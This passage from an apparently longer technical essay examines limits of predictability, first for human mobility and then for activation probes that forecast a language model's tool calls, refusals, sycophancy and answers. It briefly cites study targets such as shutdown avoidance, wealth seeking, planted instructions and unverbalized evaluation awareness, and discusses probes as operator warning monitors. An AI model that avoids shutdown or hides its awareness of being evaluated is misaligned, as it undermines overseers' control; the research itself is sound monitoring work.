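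*Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to three other datasets and compared the limits with the accuracy of actual models.

| Dataset | Estimated limit | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov (Lyon) | 50% | 76% |
| Nokia (Lake Geneva) | 65% | 78% |
| GeoLife (Beijing) | 43% | 70% |

They also cite a 2013 study by Lu and co-authors, who estimated a limit of 88% on phone records and then reached 91% with a simple model that used only the person's current location. These results show that the method can produce limits that are too low, although none of them exceeds the 93% figure on Song and colleagues' own data.

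A correct upper bound can't be surpassed by a predictor with the same information, except by luck. Fano's inequality is a theorem, so the likeliest fault is in the entropy that went into it. Nobody can rerun a person's week to count what else might have happened, so these studies estimate entropy from repetition within one long record. At each position, a method based on Lempel–Ziv data compression finds the shortest sequence of places that has not appeared earlier. If these sequences are long, the person often repeats old patterns and the entropy is low:

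entropy ≈ log₂ n / (average length of the new sequences)

where n is the length of the record. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the method misses dependencies between visits far apart in time. Regular behaviour then looks random, so the entropy estimate is too high and the limit too low. Their best models were neural networks that can use such distant visits.

Fano's inequality can also be used to calculate an upper limit on entropy from a predictor's accuracy. For the Lyon data, which has 2,651 places, an accuracy of 76% implies an entropy of at most 3.5 bits, about half the estimated 6.6. However, Kulkarni and colleagues calculated each limit for a dataset as a whole but averaged accuracy over individuals, and they reported the best result from several models. These choices could account for part of the gap.

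Other mistakes raise the limit. The original paper didn't state which logarithm its entropy estimator used, and some later researchers combined natural logarithms in the estimator with base-2 logarithms in Fano's inequality. This mismatch makes the entropy about 31% too low. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, found that it raised the average limit from 39% to 63% on records of encounters between phone users. They also found that the estimator overstates predictability on highly random sequences even when the logarithms match.

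Converting entropy to accuracy adds its own error, because Fano's inequality gives the highest accuracy compatible with the entropy, which can exceed the true limit. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate*, tested the method on artificial sequences with known limits. In one type with three states, the current state persists with 60% probability and the other two share the remaining 40% unequally. The true limit is 60%, but Fano's inequality gives 62% even with the exact entropy. They proved that the limit in these studies is one minus the Bayes error rate and recommended methods that estimate that rate instead.

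The limit also rises with the assumed number of possible places. With 0.8 bits of entropy, it is about 90% for 10 places, 93% for 64 and 95% for 1,000. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) examines the same effect in predicting which item a user will choose next, where the number of candidates is often a matter of judgement.

The limit for the same person also depends on what the forecaster has to predict. It can be above 90% for hourly forecasts of location, because people usually stay where they are. Kulkarni and colleagues cite work by Ikanovic and Mollgaard that put the limit at about 71% for forecasting the next different place a person goes to.

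## How close predictors that read activations come to the ceiling

Several research teams have trained probes to forecast a language model's output from its activations. On some yes-or-no questions the probes separate the two answers almost perfectly, so the ceiling there must be high. On others they do little better than chance, and a team that runs each prompt only once can't tell whether a better probe would help or the outcome depends on the sampler's random draws.

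### Forecasting the shares in repeated runs

Kortukov and colleagues come closest to measuring a ceiling. They sampled ten completions from the end of every sentence in each response, at a temperature of 1.0 (30 completions for one of the four models, according to the paper's appendix). Each sentence's label was the share of its completions that showed a given behaviour. For each of six behaviours, they trained a linear probe on the activations of one middle layer at the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts for training and another 100 for testing.

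The probes' mean absolute error was about 0.2 to 0.3 on three sets of two-option questions, which test for short-sighted choices, wealth seeking and a wish to avoid shutdown. The error was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 on three sets with free-form answers, which cover refusals, planted instructions and sycophancy. The paper also gives a "binarized accuracy", which counts a forecast as right if it falls on the same side of 50% as the label. This accuracy ranged from 64% to 91% across the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and exceeded 70% in 20 of them.

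Binarized accuracy compares the forecast with the majority outcome of several runs, so its limit differs from the accuracy ceiling. On the developer's 100 prompts, a predictor with the exact call rates would be right in only 86% of single runs, but its binarized accuracy would be 91.7% with labels from ten runs per prompt and 95.2% with labels from 30. A binarized accuracy of 91% could therefore be at the limit or well below it, depending on how many prompts have call rates near 50%.

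Part of the absolute error comes from label noise. Even a predictor that gave the exact rate would differ from a label based on ten runs by up to 0.12 on average, so noise could explain much of an error of 0.1 but less than half of an error of 0.3.

The probes had a lower error than a constant forecast of the average rate in every combination. But the constant forecast that minimizes absolute error is the median, and its error can be much lower than that of the average. If 8% of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, always forecasting 0.08 gives an error of 0.147, while always forecasting 0 gives an error of 0.08. The choices of gpt-oss-20b without steering were about this lopsided. It chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of runs, so a forecaster who always named the other option would be right about 92% of the time without reading any activations.

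The averages also mix positions with very different ceilings, including sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already appear in the text.

Kortukov and colleagues acknowledge that their simple probes don't establish how accurate such forecasts could get. The completions they collected could be used to estimate this limit, for example by holding out one run at a time. They count a prompt as certain if all ten responses agree, which is too lenient for estimating the limit. If the more likely outcome has a probability of 95%, all ten runs agree 60% of the time, and even at 74% they agree about 5% of the time.

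*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) forecasts whole outcome distributions. The researchers took one answer by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct to each of ten multiple-choice maths questions. They resampled the continuation at every token to get a distribution of final answers, using the method Bigelow and colleagues developed to find forking tokens. They then trained a linear probe to predict each distribution from the activations at that token. The probe's average loss was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for assigning all probability to the majority answer and 1.53 for treating every answer as equally likely.

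The loss in this study is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the excess loss under logarithmic scoring. The sampler's randomness doesn't contribute to it, so the best possible value is zero on any set of prompts, apart from noise in the resampled distributions. By this measure, the probe came fairly close to that value.

However, a loss of 0.11 doesn't determine how far the probe's accuracy falls below the ceiling. Forecasting 40/60 when the truth is 60/40 has a divergence of only 0.08 (with natural logarithms) but lowers accuracy by 20 points, while forecasting 90/10 when the truth is 70/30 has a divergence of 0.15 and doesn't lower accuracy. The test was also easy, because the held-out tokens came from the same texts as the training tokens and the outcome distribution usually changes little from one token to the next.

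### Forecasting the outcome of a single run

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) tried to forecast answers before the model had written any reasoning. They asked five instruction-tuned models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) four kinds of yes-or-no question and sampled the reasoning and answers at temperature 0.7. On 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, once over runs that ended in "yes" and once over runs that ended in "no". They then ranked 500 new questions by how well their activations lined up with the difference between the two averages.

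For every model, the AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether social behaviour is acceptable. It was between 0.81 and 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. These figures are slightly too high because the team chose the layer with the highest AUC on the test questions. Each label came from a single answer, so the study has no ceiling to compare the AUCs with.

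*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the developer's problem. It forecasts whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, will call a tool, using two benchmarks of user requests and the recommended sampling settings. Just before the first token of reasoning, a linear probe had an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. This is another single-run study with no estimate of the ceiling. The best possible AUC on the developer's 100 prompts is 0.938, so most of these real decisions must have been easier to rank than the developer's invented ones.

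### What a high score shows

No predictor's expected accuracy can exceed the ceiling, so any measured accuracy is a lower limit on the ceiling, give or take sampling error. If a probe is right in 95% of fresh runs, the ceiling is about 95% or higher. The same lower limit holds for a forecaster who has only the prompt, the weights and enough computing power, because they can compute the activations from those.

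A predictor's AUC is a lower limit on the best possible AUC, which is less informative than a limit on accuracy. Suppose calls and non-calls are equally common, a share u of the prompts has an even chance of either, and the outcome of every other prompt is certain. The best ranking puts the certain calls at the top, the certain non-calls at the bottom and the even prompts in between. It can't separate a call from a non-call when both come from even prompts. These ties make up a share u² of the call/non-call pairs, and each counts as half. The best AUC is therefore 1 − u²/2, while the accuracy ceiling is 1 − u/2.

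| Best possible AUC | Share of even prompts | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 93% |
| 0.999 | 4% | 98% |

A perfect predictor would have an AUC of 0.95 on a set where almost a third of the prompts are coin flips, so an AUC that high doesn't imply near-certainty. Consistent with this, Esakkiraja and colleagues report in the tool-call study that the probe's forecast before the reasoning matched the forecast at the end of the reasoning in "over 80%" of cases, and the later forecast was almost always right.

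### What a low score leaves open

A probe may score low because sampling is random, because the probe is too simple, or because the outcome depends on computation the model has not done yet. A low score therefore does not show that the ceiling is low. More evidence is needed to tell which explanation applies, and the published results already include some of it.

For logical deduction, Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answer during the reasoning. That would explain the weak probes, but it doesn't settle whether the answer is random, since a long calculation can have only one possible result. Their accuracy figures help settle this because the correct answer follows from the question. Someone could therefore predict in advance that the model will answer correctly, and that prediction would be right as often as the model is.

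| Model | Anachronisms: AUC of probe | Anachronisms: correct answers | Logic: AUC of probe | Logic: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 77.2% | 0.688 | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 87.8% | 0.878 | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 67.2% | 0.707 | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 78.8% | 0.690 | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 87.0% | 0.778 | 88.6% |

Qwen 2.5 7B answered 88.6% of the logic questions correctly, so always forecasting the correct answer would be right that often, and the accuracy ceiling is at least about that high. If the two answers were equally common and the errors were split evenly between them, this forecast would have an AUC of about 0.89, well above the probe's 0.778. Much of the probe's error is therefore avoidable, at least for someone who can solve the problems. Gemma 2 2B got only 62.2% right, so the same reasoning gives only a weak lower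 bound on its ceiling, and its answers could be largely random.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports an even wider gap. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 artificial reasoning problems when it wrote out its reasoning, so the ceiling before the first word was at least about that high. Yet a small probe on the activations at the end of the prompt identified the final answer only 17.8% of the time, no better than chance (18.0%). Larger probes memorized more of the training examples but forecast new ones no better. The model had probably not worked out the answer yet, even though the prompt almost completely determined it.

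A probe's accuracy also depends on its training data. Kortukov and colleagues trained one probe only on activations from final answers. Its forecasts from early sentences were much worse than those of the probe trained on whole responses, tested on the same runs. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network reduced the error only slightly.

A probe can do worse than one applied earlier in the same text, which shows that it is below the ceiling. In the tool-call study, the AUC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and later recovered to nearly 1. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the best possible AUC can't fall as the text grows, because a forecaster can always repeat the earlier forecast. The drop must come from the probe, which reads the activations at a single position and may miss information that was readable a few tokens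 earlier.

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B reads a group conversation, reasons about it and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe forecast this decision with an AUC of only 0.664. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

A separate experiment in the same paper gives a hint about the ceiling. While training the model by reinforcement learning, Mendi and Bent sampled each prompt eight times at a temperature of 0.8. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight runs earned the same reward, which for a two-way choice marked right or wrong means they made the same decision. With 16 runs per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, only about 3 in 16 groups were unanimous. The larger groups alone can't explain the drop, so temperature probably matters a lot. If the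 probed runs agreed as often as those at 0.8, a far better forecast was possible, but if they agreed only as often as those at 1.0, random sampling may explain much of the shortfall. The training prompts and the partly trained model differ from those in the probe test, so these counts can't replace repeated runs of the test prompts.

Probes can also be weak when randomness is an unlikely cause. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found a median AUC of only 0.661 for the best of ten linear probes, on an outcome they describe as robust to resampling.

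Running each test prompt a second time is often enough to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a probe forecasts which of two outcomes will occur and is right in 70% of runs. If two runs of the same prompt agree 95% of the time, the ceiling is at least 95%, so at least 25 percentage points of the probe's error are avoidable in principle. If they agree 58% of the time, the ceiling is at most 70%, so the probe has reached it.

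### A readable answer is not yet a decision

Han and colleagues argue that a successful probe may be detecting the next word, though researchers often treat its success as evidence that the model's answer is already determined. A model that compares several candidates in its reasoning has to name them, and just before each name the activations must contain the information needed to produce it.

One experiment tested probes at the token before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, in texts where it had not yet named the right one. With Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases, against a chance rate of 23.4%. A second probe of the same design, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was correct in 22.1% of cases, against a chance rate of 18.6%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The final answer became readable from the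 activations only when the model was about to write it. Probes identified it in 18.2% of cases 16 tokens before it appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% at four tokens before and 85.7% at one token before.

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with a different probe, which read all the reasoning so far. They could predict the final answer much more easily than the next mention. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so it's unclear which change reversed the result.

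The lower limit on the ceiling holds despite this objection, because a probe that detects the next word still forecasts correctly at that position. The objection does weaken the claim that an operator would get useful warning, since one token leaves almost no time to step in. It applies less to probes that read the activations before any reasoning, as in the yes-or-no and tool-call studies, because the answer usually appears much later.

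An early, accurate forecast doesn't show that the reasoning has no influence. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. When they inserted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, where probes are nearly perfect. Reasoning could still overturn these answers, but the models rarely wrote reasoning that did so. The claim that "the model has decided" also covers runs in which the reasoning goes differently, and a forecast's accuracy on the runs that actually occur doesn't test those.

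Steering gives more direct evidence that a model's activations affect whether it calls a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations just before the reasoning in runs with a tool call and in runs without one, and computed the difference. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the tool-call decisions made with reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark.

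### What activations add to the prompt text

If a probe at the end of the prompt predicts better than a predictor that reads only the text, the advantage comes from computation the model has already done. Researchers have to train both kinds of predictor on the same runs to measure this advantage.

Mendi and Bent compared the probe with a simple text classifier based on word frequencies. Before the reasoning, the classifier had an AUC of 0.631 and the probe 0.664, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in either figure. They then fine-tuned the same language model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. The text classifier scored about the same, 0.621, while the probe reached 0.997. Reading activations therefore helped far more when the decision was the next token than when a long stretch of reasoning was still to come, where it added almost nothing.

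Zur and colleagues also used a stronger comparison than word frequencies, a probe that read the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same question and the reasoning so far. Its loss was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the probe on the model that wrote the text. The Gemma probe achieved about nine tenths of the other probe's improvement over naming the majority answer. The remaining gap may reflect something specific to the writing model, as the paper suggests, but Gemma is also the smaller model and may be worse at processing the maths.

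The anachronism questions are the clearest evidence that activations can reveal more than the question itself. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 67.2% of them correctly, so a forecaster who knew every correct answer but nothing about the model would often mispredict its answers. The probe had an AUC of 0.988, so it also predicted most of the model's mistakes. A text classifier trained on the model's own answers might learn some of those mistakes and would be a fairer comparison.

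The text alone may be enough to predict tool calls. In one of the benchmarks, some prompts list no tools, so forecasting those doesn't require a probe. The other benchmark takes requests that fit the available tools from one collection and requests that don't from another, so a probe could do well by recognizing which collection a prompt comes from. Mendi and Bent found this problem in their own data. When they tested within one type of conversation, the score before the reasoning fell close to the text classifier's. An AUC above 0.95 therefore shows that the tool calls are predictable, but not that predicting them requires activations.

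### What a study should report

To let readers judge how close a predictor comes to the ceiling, a study should give:

- the reading rule, the exact position of the forecast and the information the predictor had
- the model version, the temperature, any truncation and the token limit, including how unfinished runs were counted
- the number of runs per prompt and the count of each outcome, so that others can estimate the ceiling and subtract label noise
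- accuracy on fresh single runs next to a ceiling estimated for the same prompts, with a margin of error for both
- a proper score, if the forecasts are probabilities
- the results of the best constant forecast and of a text-only predictor trained on the same runs
- separate results for each type of prompt, and for the prompts whose outcomes vary

Researchers should also state how they chose the layer. Mendi and Bent chose it using only the training data, and they trained further probes on shuffled labels to see what score chance alone would produce.

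Repeated runs are practical in most of these designs. Kortukov and colleagues resampled after every sentence, which takes a lot of compute because each response needs hundreds of completions. A study that forecasts only from the end of the prompt needs extra runs only from that position. Ten runs of each of 500 test questions would produce 5,000 answers, and even a second run of each question would narrow the range in which the ceiling can lie.
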